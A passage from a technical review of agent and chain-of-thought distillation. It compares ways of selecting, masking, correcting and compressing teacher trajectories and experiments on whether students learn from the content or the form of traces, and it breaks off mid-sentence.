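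The thoughts in these runs come before real actions and real responses, so they are more faithful than thoughts added to a finished record. But they belong to a new run by a different model. Once the hint is removed, the text no longer explains how the agent knew what to try first. Penaloza and colleagues' results are evidence that the student can act well without the hint, but not that the original agent reasoned the same way.

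## Choosing which trajectories and which steps to train on

The usual way to select training runs is to keep those that end in the correct answer, as Kang and colleagues did. This outcome filter is cheap and requires no judgement about individual steps, but it can go wrong in both directions. Take two invented runs on the stock question, both of which find the right prices of 10 and 70 dollars:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
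|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for both share prices | Searches for both share prices |
| 2 | Searches for the address of Apple's head office | Works out that 100 dollars bought 10 shares |
| 3 | Writes that the price rose by 700% | Runs the code 10 * 70 and gets 700 |
| 4 | Takes 700% of 100 dollars and answers 700 dollars | Subtracts the original 100 dollars and answers 600 dollars |
| Outcome filter | Keeps the run | Discards the run |

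Run A contains a useless search and a statement that is false because the price rose by 600%. A second error, in step 4, happens to cancel the first. The student would train on all of Run A and none of Run B, even though Run B is sound until the last step, which gives the profit instead of the value.

*AgentLens* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed the way run A did. Among runs that passed the tests on 47 programming tasks, 10.7% were "Lucky Passes", which reached a correct result through a weak process such as brute-force trial and error. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, so filtering by outcome is much safer with some teachers than with others.

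Discarding the sound work in failed runs may be the bigger loss. SWE-smith is a collection of about 25,000 recorded runs in which an agent tries to fix software bugs, and its developers discarded about 61% of them because the final program failed its tests. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) read 20 runs by hand for *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* and classified at most 24% of the steps in failed runs as mistakes.

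### Judging the process as well as the result

One remedy is to add a second test. *WebWatcher* (2025) describes a research agent trained only on runs that reach the right answer, pass a step-by-step consistency check by GPT-4o, and contain at least three tool calls. *ClawTrack* (2026) requires a correct outcome and an average process score of at least 0.65 from a model that grades each turn. Both rules would probably reject run A, but they would still reject run B.

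*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) selects runs without requiring them to succeed. A reviewing model judges each run without seeing its outcome, keeping failed runs in which the agent responded sensibly to what it saw and removing successful runs that relied on a leaked answer.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares selection by behaviour with selection by outcome for agents that learn to fine-tune other models. The student trained on well-behaved runs scored 30.66 overall, and the one trained on successful runs scored 26.13. Selecting for behaviour seems to have made the agent more reliable but not more skilled. The student trained on well-behaved runs completed at least one successful training run in all 12 settings, while the other never did in two of them. However, the student trained on successful runs improved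 results in slightly more settings (8, against 7).

### Removing single steps from the loss

A developer can also keep the run and exclude only its bad steps. Using the earlier notation for agent distillation, we can give each step a weight $w_{\tau,t}$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{\tau,t}\,\log p_S\big(r_t,\,a_t\mid x,\,\tau_{<t};\,\theta\big).$$

If every weight is 1, the student trains on all the runs. The outcome filter sets every weight in a failed run to 0. In Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, a critic model labels each step of the failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful, and only the harmful steps get a weight of 0. The harmful steps stay in the context, so the student can learn how the agent recovered from an error without learning to make it. In run B, the method would mask only the final subtraction. It would mask nothing in run A, because all steps in successful runs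 keep a weight of 1.

Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 coding model with 32 billion parameters on SWE-smith runs. Claude 4 Sonnet was the critic and cost 660 dollars for 5,000 runs. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults:

| Training runs | Faults fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5 |
| 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked | 29.7 |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5 |
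| 5,000 successful | 30.9 |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2 |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4 |

Failed runs alone produced 90% of the improvement that successful runs did, so the outcome filter discards a lot of useful text. Masking added 1.3 points to the result for successful runs. That gain is modest given that the student trained on twice as many runs and that two students differing only in their random seed differ by 1.1 points on average. The share of faults that the student fixed at least once in seven attempts stayed at 45.8%.

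The critic was also inaccurate. On 444 steps that people had labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it called harmful were not harmful. This may explain why the score fell when steps in successful runs were masked too. The prompt told the critic to imagine the shortest correct solution and to call any step that deviated from that solution harmful, but some successful runs may have succeeded because of their detours.

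Other developers do mask steps in successful runs. *WebSTAR* (2025) reports that grading each action in successful computer-use runs, and training only on the good ones, halved the data and consistently improved performance. *Iris* (2026), a report on a search agent, describes a more cautious approach that masks at most 10% of the agent's turns in any run. The masked turns include redundant searches, invented tool names and reasoning that doesn't match the action the agent then took. Most filters don't check whether the teacher's reasoning matches its actions.

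### Letting the student act and the teacher correct

All the runs so far show the teacher's work, including decisions that a smaller model can't reproduce. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, have the student produce most of its own training text:

1. The student learns the basic format from teacher runs on 20% of the tasks.
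2. It attempts new tasks alone and finishes each run.
3. If the answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest error and replaces that one step.
4. The student continues from the corrected step. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times.
5. The researchers keep the run if it ends in the right answer, and fine-tune the student on it.

For run B, the teacher would replace only the subtraction. The student would then train on its own search and calculation, followed by the teacher's last step.

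The argument for this method concerns how errors accumulate. Suppose a run has $H$ steps and the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each one. If $c$ is the expected number of wrong steps, then the bounds for imitating the teacher's runs and for student-centred distillation are

$$c_{\text{student}}\le c_{\text{teacher}}+\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_{\text{student}}\le c_{\text{teacher}}+H\varepsilon.$$

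With ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the first bound allows 2.25 extra errors and the second 0.5. The first grows faster because, as Zhong and colleagues described, one mistake takes the student outside the situations in the teacher's runs. But in the first bound $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the teacher reaches, and in the second it is the rate in situations the student reaches. Training is supposed to achieve a low rate in the student's own situations, so the second bound assumes much of the benefit. Lyu and colleagues call that bound a conditional result, not a guarantee.

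Their measurements are more persuasive. The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the student had 7 billion parameters. These are average scores over eight tests of mathematics and factual questions:

| Training of the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher runs on 20% of the tasks | 41.7 |
| Teacher runs on all the tasks | 43.0 |
| Teacher runs on 20%, then corrected student runs | 46.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 52.3 |

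Five times as many teacher runs raised the score by only 1.3 points, while the corrected student runs raised it by 4.4. The largest gain came from reinforcement learning, which took the student slightly past its teacher's score of 51.1. During this training, the student restarts just before its original error. It receives a large reward for the right final answer, and otherwise a smaller one for matching the teacher's correction or at least avoiding the old mistake. When the student started each task from the beginning instead, the score was only 48.4.

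A right final answer is the only evidence that the teacher's correction was good, so the outcome filter can still pass a bad correction. The finished text also reads as one agent's work, although two models wrote it, and it omits the mistake that prompted the correction. Still, the steps after the correction actually continue from it, whereas ProST added its critic's comments to runs that had already finished.

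### Certifying the plan

In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) work on a task where software can check the whole result. Their system translates a request into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a planner searches for a solution. When something fails, an orchestrator chooses one of 21 repair routines, such as removing an invented condition or reordering actions. The cycle repeats until a validator confirms that the plan reaches the goal.

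GPT-5-mini was the teacher orchestrator. The researchers kept only runs that ended in a valid plan, then turned about 200 of these into 5,000 by rephrasing requests and renaming objects. Each routine has a number that takes up a single token, and the loss covers only that token:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid s).$$

Here $s$ is a text description of the problem's current state, including the validator's errors, and $a^\star$ is the routine the teacher chose. Three fixed rules handle the obvious cases, such as a syntax error, which account for about a third of the decisions.

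With an 8-billion-parameter student, the system solved 94.9% of the problems in PlanBench, a planning benchmark, and the teacher solved 91.6%. On scheduling and travel problems, the system solved 88.8% and the teacher 51.5%. The cost of choosing routines fell from about 18 cents per task to 0.4 cents. Mangannavar and colleagues attribute the lead over the teacher partly to the filter, because the student imitates only runs that worked, and partly to the fixed rules. They call the filter essential, but they compare the system with prompted models, not with a student trained on unfiltered runs.

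The paper also describes each accepted run as "a sequence of demonstrably correct (state, agent) decisions". This is too strong, because a run can call a useless routine, recover and still end in a valid plan. The pipeline uses another language model to remove runs with valid plans but noisy or nonsensical steps, which cuts the 5,000 runs to about 2,000. The validator also doesn't compare the formal problem with the original request. If the translation leaves out one person's busy hour, the validator will accept a plan that books a meeting in that hour. The student writes only a number, so there is no written reasoning to assess.

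### Running the tools before writing the reasoning

In most pipelines, a question comes first and the teacher's tool calls may fail. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, reverse the order:

1. A language model drafts an abstract workflow, such as "find the company, retrieve its figures, analyse them".
2. A search program fills each place with a tool whose inputs are available from earlier steps.
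3. Software chooses concrete values and runs the tools, discarding workflows that fail.
4. A language model checks that the recorded run is consistent, then writes three user questions that it could answer, along with the reasoning and the answers.

In the stock example, the pipeline would look up two share prices and run the calculation before writing a question about $100 of Apple stock. About 81% of the workflows it assembled were valid, compared with 15% for Toucan, a pipeline that starts from questions.

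The tool calls and their results are a true record. The reasoning isn't, and it can't be, because a search program chose the tools and no model reasoned its way to them. To see whether such reasoning is useful, the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 examples. In one version the loss covered everything the student writes, and in the other it excluded the reasoning and covered only tool calls and final answers:

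| Measure and student size | Before fine-tuning | Reasoning left out of the loss | Reasoning included in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a final answer (%), 4B | 41.0 | 59.5 | 35.0 |
| Tasks with a final answer (%), 9B | 53.5 | 86.0 | 17.5 |
| Correct numbers in answers (%), 4B | 5.5 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Correct numbers in answers (%), 9B | 5.9 | 8.3 | 6.4 |

Students trained on the reasoning did much worse on the first measure, which is how often they gave any answer. The larger one made 6.7 tool calls per task, compared with 4.0 for its counterpart. It may have run out of turns before answering, since the test allowed only eight. Even the best students rarely gave the right numbers.

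Ouajdi and colleagues suggest that the reasoning made poor training data because it was written after the fact to explain recorded calls. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Both models could already reason before fine-tuning, and training on any unfamiliar style of reasoning might have disrupted them. Training on a third set of examples, in which a model wrote its reasoning before choosing each tool, would show whether the timing matters.

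### Why the best solver taught worst

These rules select among runs from a given teacher, but developers also have to choose the teacher. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, compared four teachers on the same 8,100 command-line tasks, all of which every teacher had solved. The software around the agent, the student models and the training settings were also the same. The scores are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

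| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per run | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Training on the weakest solver's runs produced the best student, while the strongest solver's runs produced the worst. An outcome filter can't distinguish between these runs because they all succeeded.

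DeepSeek's longer runs gave its students more steps to learn from, but that doesn't explain why they did better than Claude's. When Yang and colleagues compared DeepSeek's shortest and longest successful runs on the same harder tasks, the 32-billion-parameter student scored slightly higher with the shortest runs (13.9% against 12.7%). Practice in recovering from errors doesn't explain the difference either. On 1,700 tasks where no teacher's run contained an error message, DeepSeek's student scored 19.1% and Claude's 10.5%.

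The researchers' explanation is that DeepSeek looks before it acts. They measure this with the targeted observation ratio,

$$\text{TOR}=\frac{\text{number of actions preceded by a look at a related file or folder}}{\text{number of actions}}.$$

Printing a script before editing it counts, but listing an unrelated folder doesn't. The ratio was 13.4% for DeepSeek and 2.5% for Claude. A strong model can often predict what a file contains and edit it without reading it first, but a student trained to copy the edit may be unable to make that prediction. Liu and colleagues' student models had the same problem when their teachers skipped searches.

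The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers told one teacher, Claude, to inspect the relevant files before changing anything. Its ratio rose to 6.6%, and its 32-billion-parameter student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. Claude also solved more tasks (95.4%, up from 88.7%). But the ratio doesn't fully explain the students' scores, since Qwen3.5-Plus had nearly the same ratio (6.5%) and its student scored only 17.2%.

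They also masked some of DeepSeek's inspection commands, which the student normally learns to write. Ordinary observation masking leaves out the tool's replies instead. Masking commands that looked at files relevant to a later action lowered the larger student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%, while masking the same number of turns with other inspection commands lowered it only to 19.7%. The 2.5-point gap is about two of the 89 test tasks, so it supports the explanation only weakly.

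Failed runs were also useful here, but only to the larger student. It scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs, slightly more than after training on 8,100 successful Claude runs. The smaller student scored 3.5% after training on the failed DeepSeek runs, compared with 5.6% after training on the successful Claude runs.

The matched design leaves out tasks that only the strongest teacher can solve, where that teacher's runs might be most useful. The study therefore shows that a teacher's skill at solving tasks poorly predicts how useful its runs are for training on tasks that every teacher can solve. It does not show that a weak teacher is the better choice overall.

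### What shorter traces save and cost

Selection can go further and remove steps from the text itself. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, studied this with ordinary chains of thought. Two large teachers wrote about 283,000 correct traces each, and two other models shortened them to between 9% and 21% of their length, with instructions to keep the essential steps. These are the students' overall accuracies, in percent, after full fine-tuning on traces from the Qwen3.5 teacher:

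| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama-70B | Shortened by Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |

Full traces gave the highest overall accuracy for every student, with both teachers. But shortened traces made training 2 to 7.6 times faster and the students' own reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. Part of the lost accuracy may come from less training, since each student went through its traces once and the shortened ones had 12 to 30% as many tokens.

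Removing the reasoning altogether did more damage. The best answer-only student scored 78.1%, compared with 86.2% for the same model trained on full traces, and some other answer-only students never learned to end their output. Truncating traces to the length of the Ministral versions was usually worse than having a model rewrite them, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, so the content of a short trace matters as well as its length.

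The losses were largest in medicine, where the traces contain many facts, such as doses, that a summary can't safely drop. The one exception in mathematics was Llama-3.1-8B, which scored higher with shortened traces (70.2% and 68.1%) than with full ones (67.1%), because after training on full traces it often reached the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

These results qualify Tang and Zhao's finding that long traces harm a small model. Trained on hundreds of thousands of examples instead of 1,879, even a student with 0.8 billion parameters did best with the full text. Shortening also makes the trace a less accurate record, because much of what it removes is the teacher's hesitation and abandoned attempts. In an agent's run, a compressor that treated looking at a file as padding would remove the steps that Yang and colleagues found most useful.

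### What selection can certify

An outcome filter checks the answer, execution-first generation checks that the actions ran, a critic judges each step, and a validator checks a plan against the formal problem it receives. These checks all happen before the student is trained, so they can't show whether it will use a step it has learned to write. A student trained on DeepSeek's runs could learn to print a file and then make the edit it would have made anyway. Students that learned to look first scored higher, which suggests that at least some of them use what they find. A direct test would be to change the file's contents and see whether the edit changes too.

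## Which features of a trace the student learns from

Developers who filter runs or mask bad steps assume that a student learns from the content of the steps. It might instead learn from their form, such as a habit of planning first and checking later. And if the trace is an agent's run, it might mostly learn to operate the tools. To separate these possibilities, researchers alter one feature of the traces, train a new student on the altered text and see whether its score falls. For the stock question, the alterations could look like this:

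| Alteration | Training text after the question |
|---|---|
| None | 100 dollars bought 10 shares, and each is now worth 70 dollars. The answer is 700 dollars. |
| Trace after the answer | The answer is 700 dollars. 100 dollars bought 10 shares, and each is now worth 70 dollars. |
| Shuffled words | Shares now 100 each dollars and 10 worth bought dollars is 70. The answer is 700 dollars. |
| Wrong steps | 100 dollars bought 3 shares, and each is now worth 20 dollars. The answer is 700 dollars. |
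| Trace from another question | The train covered 120 miles in 2 hours, so its speed was 60. The answer is 700 dollars. |

If a student trained on altered traces scores as well as one trained on the originals, it didn't need the feature that was changed. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the altered traces may also be harder for the student to write.

### Moving the trace behind the answer

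Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tried the first two alterations on three small students. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the traces for three multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers on CommonsenseQA:

| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
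| Trace, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then trace | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled trace, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then shuffled trace | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

Every student did best on all three tests when the trace came after the answer. A trace in that position can't help the student produce the answer, so the whole gain must come from how training changed the student's parameters, as with Hsieh and colleagues' students.

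Shuffling the words of the trace lowered scores by at most 3 points on any test when the trace came last, but by far more when it came first. On QuaRel, whose questions have two options, Gemma-2B fell to 20.5%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the student must often have failed to give a valid answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced most of the words with a mask symbol. Students that had to write this text first often filled their whole output with mask symbols. At least part of the drop therefore comes from trouble producing the text rather than from losing a line of reasoning.

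Wadhwa and colleagues estimated which few words in a trace most influenced a trained model's answer, and placed only those words after the answer. GPT-2 trained this way scored 71.3%, slightly more than with full traces. Words chosen with Word2Vec, an older method of representing word meanings, gave almost no gain (63.8%), so the choice of words mattered. Extra computation explains only part of the benefit of writing a trace first. GPT-2 improved when it had to produce a fixed string of meaningless tokens before answering, but it never matched students trained on real traces.

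These tests provide little evidence about long derivations, because they use everyday questions, which rarely need one. The teacher also had the correct label when it generated the traces. The trace in the published example opens with "The answer is B", so a student trained on such text would give its answer before any reasoning, even when the trace is placed before the final answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found nearly the opposite about order for long traces, in which a model reflects, backtracks and checks itself. The structure of these traces was critical, while the content of individual steps had minimal impact. Students did about as well after training on incorrect samples, or on traces without the usual reasoning keywords. The two results can both be right, because the trace may help in a one-step question by linking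 the question to a few relevant words, while in a long problem each step has to build on earlier ones.

But an incorrect sample is a weak test of whether the student learns from a trace's content, because most of its steps may be sound, as in Slinko and colleagues' failed coding runs. A stricter test needs traces in which every step is known to be wrong.

### Correct answers after wrong steps

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, built such traces with fixed rules. One question lists ten dated facts about Morus Hasratyan's career and asks which other employer Hasratyan had while working for Haigazian University. The correct trace first classifies the relation between the two periods ("during"), then cites the fact that Hasratyan worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The wrong trace gives another relation and cites an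 irrelevant job. Both traces end with the correct answer, the museum.

The students trained on answers alone, on correct traces or on wrong traces. The researchers used three sets of questions. CoTemp QA contains questions about time like the one above, MARCO contains real search queries with long passages, and bAbI contains simple puzzles that require combining facts. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

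| Questions | Student | Answers alone | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.33 | 52.88 | 63.88 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.65 | 39.55 | 45.58 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.88 | 82.02 | 79.30 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.41 | 95.21 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.41 | 86.17 |

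On CoTemp QA, both small students scored higher with wrong traces than with correct ones, by 11 points in one case. Correct traces did better on MARCO, for Llama on bAbI, and for the 8-billion-parameter student on CoTemp QA, and in four of the seven comparisons overall. Bhambri and colleagues describe the 8-billion-parameter result as consistent with the others, but it contradicts the most striking one. The experiments establish that a student can score well without correct traces, and that adding correct traces to the answers can lower its score.

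Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learn the pattern of a trace and ignore its meaning. For example, one small Llama student trained on wrong traces cited a job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell and then answered "History Museum of Armenia". But training on wrong traces encourages a student to ignore them, since an answer based on the cited fact would always be wrong and would raise the loss. A good score after such training shows that a student can learn to work around a useless trace, but not that a student trained on correct traces does the same.

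The student may also have had little to learn from the correct traces. Finding the deciding fact is most of the problem, but these traces state it without comparing any dates. Choosing the fact in the trace is about as hard as choosing it in the answer.

On MARCO, the two kinds of trace seem to have differed in more than correctness. Students trained on wrong passages cited the right passage more often than students trained on right ones (52.5% versus 40.6% for Qwen), and their traces were longer. This makes the MARCO scores weaker evidence for either side than the CoTemp QA scores.

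In a second experiment, Bhambri and colleagues compared the value of a trace as training text with its value to a reader. They collected DeepSeek-R1's long traces for CoTemp QA, and had GPT-4o-mini write summaries and explanations of them. They then recruited 100 people in four groups of 25. Each group saw five questions with one kind of trace and rated them from 1 to 5:

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-based correct traces |
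|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Readers rated R1's traces worst, but these traces made the best training text for every student except Qwen3-8B. The rule-based traces, which readers liked best, made the worst training text. R1's traces go through the jobs one by one and compare their dates, which is tiring to read but gives the student the intermediate work that the rule-based traces skip. However, the traces differ in length, style and content, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. Readers also rated the traces for faithfulness, but the questionnaire items under that heading cover gaps in the reasoning and agreement with the facts provided, so a high mark is no evidence about how the model reached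 its answer.

### Search records from the wrong maze

Students that start from a pretrained model bring their own knowledge of language and facts, which makes it hard to tell what they took from the traces. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed this complication by training models of about 380 million parameters from scratch. The task was to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and the traces were records of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

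$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n).$$

Here $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell 5 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, has a value of 5 + (3 + 4) = 12. Each time the algorithm adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it records the cell and both numbers. Software can replay this record and detect any invalid operation, which it can't do with ordinary prose.

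Some models trained on 500,000 mazes with the correct record and path. For others, the researchers swapped the records at random, so that each maze came with its own correct path but with the search record of a different maze. The columns of the table are five ways of generating test mazes. The first three produce mazes without loops, and the last two produce open, cave-like layouts. The figures are percentages of valid paths:

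| Training mazes and text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths alone | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct records | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped records | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct records | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped records | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

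Models trained on swapped records did better in nine of the ten comparisons and kept their lead after reinforcement learning. The lead also held for the Searchformer mazes when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training with different starting parameters and with a different random swap. None of the traces these models wrote was a valid search of the given maze. Most failed because they expanded a cell the search had not yet reached or moved into a wall.

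The jump from 10.0% to 83.3% on Wilson mazes therefore can't come from carrying out the written search, and the experiment doesn't show what causes it. Writing thousands of tokens may give the model room for computation that the text doesn't show, or the model may still learn how paths through a grid work from the records of other mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the tokens act like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can understand it.

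They also varied the share of swapped records in a smaller set of 50,000 mazes. Partial swaps lowered accuracy, but as the share approached 100%, accuracy recovered and matched or exceeded that of the model trained on correct records. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One plausible reason is that training on a mixture gives the model no way to determine whether the record it is writing matches the maze it is solving, so it can neither rely on the record nor safely ignore it.

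Even with correct records, another model didn't fully learn the algorithm. It trained on Wilson mazes whose records were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, and it solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Among its correct paths, the share with a valid record fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. A* works the same way on longer problems, so the model seems to have learned the style of the records better than the procedure behind them.

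Toy experiments of this kind show that a transformer can gain a great deal from traces that have nothing to do with the problem, so a gain from traces doesn't by itself show that the student uses their content. These experiments can't show that a pretrained student would behave the same way. A pretrained student already associates words with meanings, so using a relevant trace may be easier than learning to disregard it.

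Valmeekam and colleagues' test of a pretrained model supports this caution. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the records written in English. Correct records now beat swapped ones on all five kinds of maze. On depth-first mazes, the model scored 99.3% with correct records, 76.6% with swapped records and 78.2% with paths alone. They describe these results as largely consistent with those from the toy models because swapped records produced large gains over the model before fine-tuning. But training on paths alone produced gains at least as large on four of the five kinds of maze, so the swapped records contributed almost nothing. With paths alone, the model already scored 99.7% on Wilson mazes, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining, so only the unfamiliar mazes could reveal a difference.

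### Tracing sentences and attention back to the teacher

If pretrained students do learn more than a pattern, their own writing should show signs of the teacher's reasoning on new questions. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, looked for such signs by comparing three models: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. The distilled student answers a new question, and each model then assigns a probability to every sentence of that answer. For a sentence $s$ of $n$ tokens that follows a context $c$, model $M$'s probability is

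$$p_M(s)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_M(s_k\mid c,\,s_{<k})\Big).$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long sentences from scoring low merely because they are long. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give 0.6. The method then sorts the sentences into four groups:

- Shared sentences have nearly the same probability under all three models.
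- Teacher sentences are clearly more probable under the teacher than under the original student.
- Student sentences are clearly more probable under the original student than under the teacher.
- Boosted sentences are about equally probable under those two models, but distillation changed their probability, usually upwards.

Suppose a distilled student begins the stock question with "First, I should check whether the shares were split." If the teacher gives this sentence a probability of 0.6 and the original student gives it 0.2, it counts as a teacher sentence.

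In two distilled DeepSeek models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, teacher sentences were most common early in the answer, where the model analyses the question and plans. They were also more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Boosted sentences were more common in incorrect answers, so distillation can also strengthen unhelpful habits.

This is good evidence that the students carry something from the teacher into new problems, but the method can't determine whether it is substance or style. The method treats a stock phrase that only the teacher uses as a teacher sentence, just as it would a clever idea. Even the marker that opens the model's reasoning counts, because the original student rarely produces it. The link with correct answers is also only a correlation. A student may find it easier to write like its teacher on problems it can already solve.

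Liu and colleagues went beyond the correlation by changing the training data. For each question they had several responses from one teacher, and chose the one with the most teacher sentences. They compared this with choosing at random and with GRAPE, an existing method that picks the response most familiar to the student. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Teacher and student | Random | GRAPE | Most teacher sentences |
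|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.2 | 55.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.9 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

The gains over random choice are modest (1.7 to 2.5 points) but appear in all four pairs. Longer responses contain more teacher sentences, but choosing the longest response worked less well, so length doesn't explain the whole gain. These results seem to conflict with REDIST, which did best when the teacher revised the student's own drafts. The two findings could both hold if a student needs text it can follow but gains nothing from steps it would have written anyway.

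*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) compares how much attention the teacher and student give to each sentence in a trace. A transformer uses attention to weigh earlier text when it predicts the next token, and some of its attention heads repeatedly attend to the same few sentences, often statements of a plan or of doubt. The researchers ran the teacher, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and the student, Llama-3.2-3B, on the same 128 teacher traces and ranked the sentences in each trace by how much attention these heads gave them.

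On mathematics problems, the rank correlation between the two models rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The overlap between their five top-ranked sentences also grew, by roughly half a sentence per trace. Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences, but most of the agreement existed before distillation. The experiment also lacks a student fine-tuned on other reasoning text, which might have shown a similar rise. Agreement on which sentences are important also doesn't establish that either model uses them to reach its answer.

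### Learning the task and learning the interface

An agent's run teaches a student both how to solve a problem and how to express the solution in a particular format. Kang and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two accounted for their small students' gains. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) supplies them separately by varying the agent's harness, which sets the prompt, action format and feedback.

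Task training uses a teacher's successful runs, but only from harnesses other than the one in the test, so the student sees how to solve the problems but not the format it will need. In what the researchers call harness rehearsal, the student uses the test harness, but the instructions spell out every operation. In one rehearsal, the student has to list the files in a folder, take the first name that doesn't start with a dot, and create a new file with that name in its title. It practises making calls and reading results, but has no problem to solve. In the stock example, task training might include a search and a calculation written as Python code, while in rehearsal the student would use the test's format to search for a given phrase and submit a given number.

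The teacher was Qwen3-32B and the student Qwen3-4B. MedAgentBench involves work with patient records, Reasoning Gym consists of generated puzzles, and BFCL multi-turn tests function calls over several exchanges. These are the success rates, in percent, in the test harness:

| Training | MedAgentBench | Reasoning Gym | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.0 | 44.6 |
| Tasks in other harnesses | 2.0 | 19.8 | 8.5 |
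| Rehearsal in the test harness | 9.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Both | 34.4 | 37.0 | 58.8 |
| Tasks in the test harness | 21.7 | 54.7 | 55.2 |

On BFCL, each kind of training made the student worse on its own, but together they raised its score by 14.2 points. We can measure how much the two depend on each other by asking how much more rehearsal helps a student that has also had task training:

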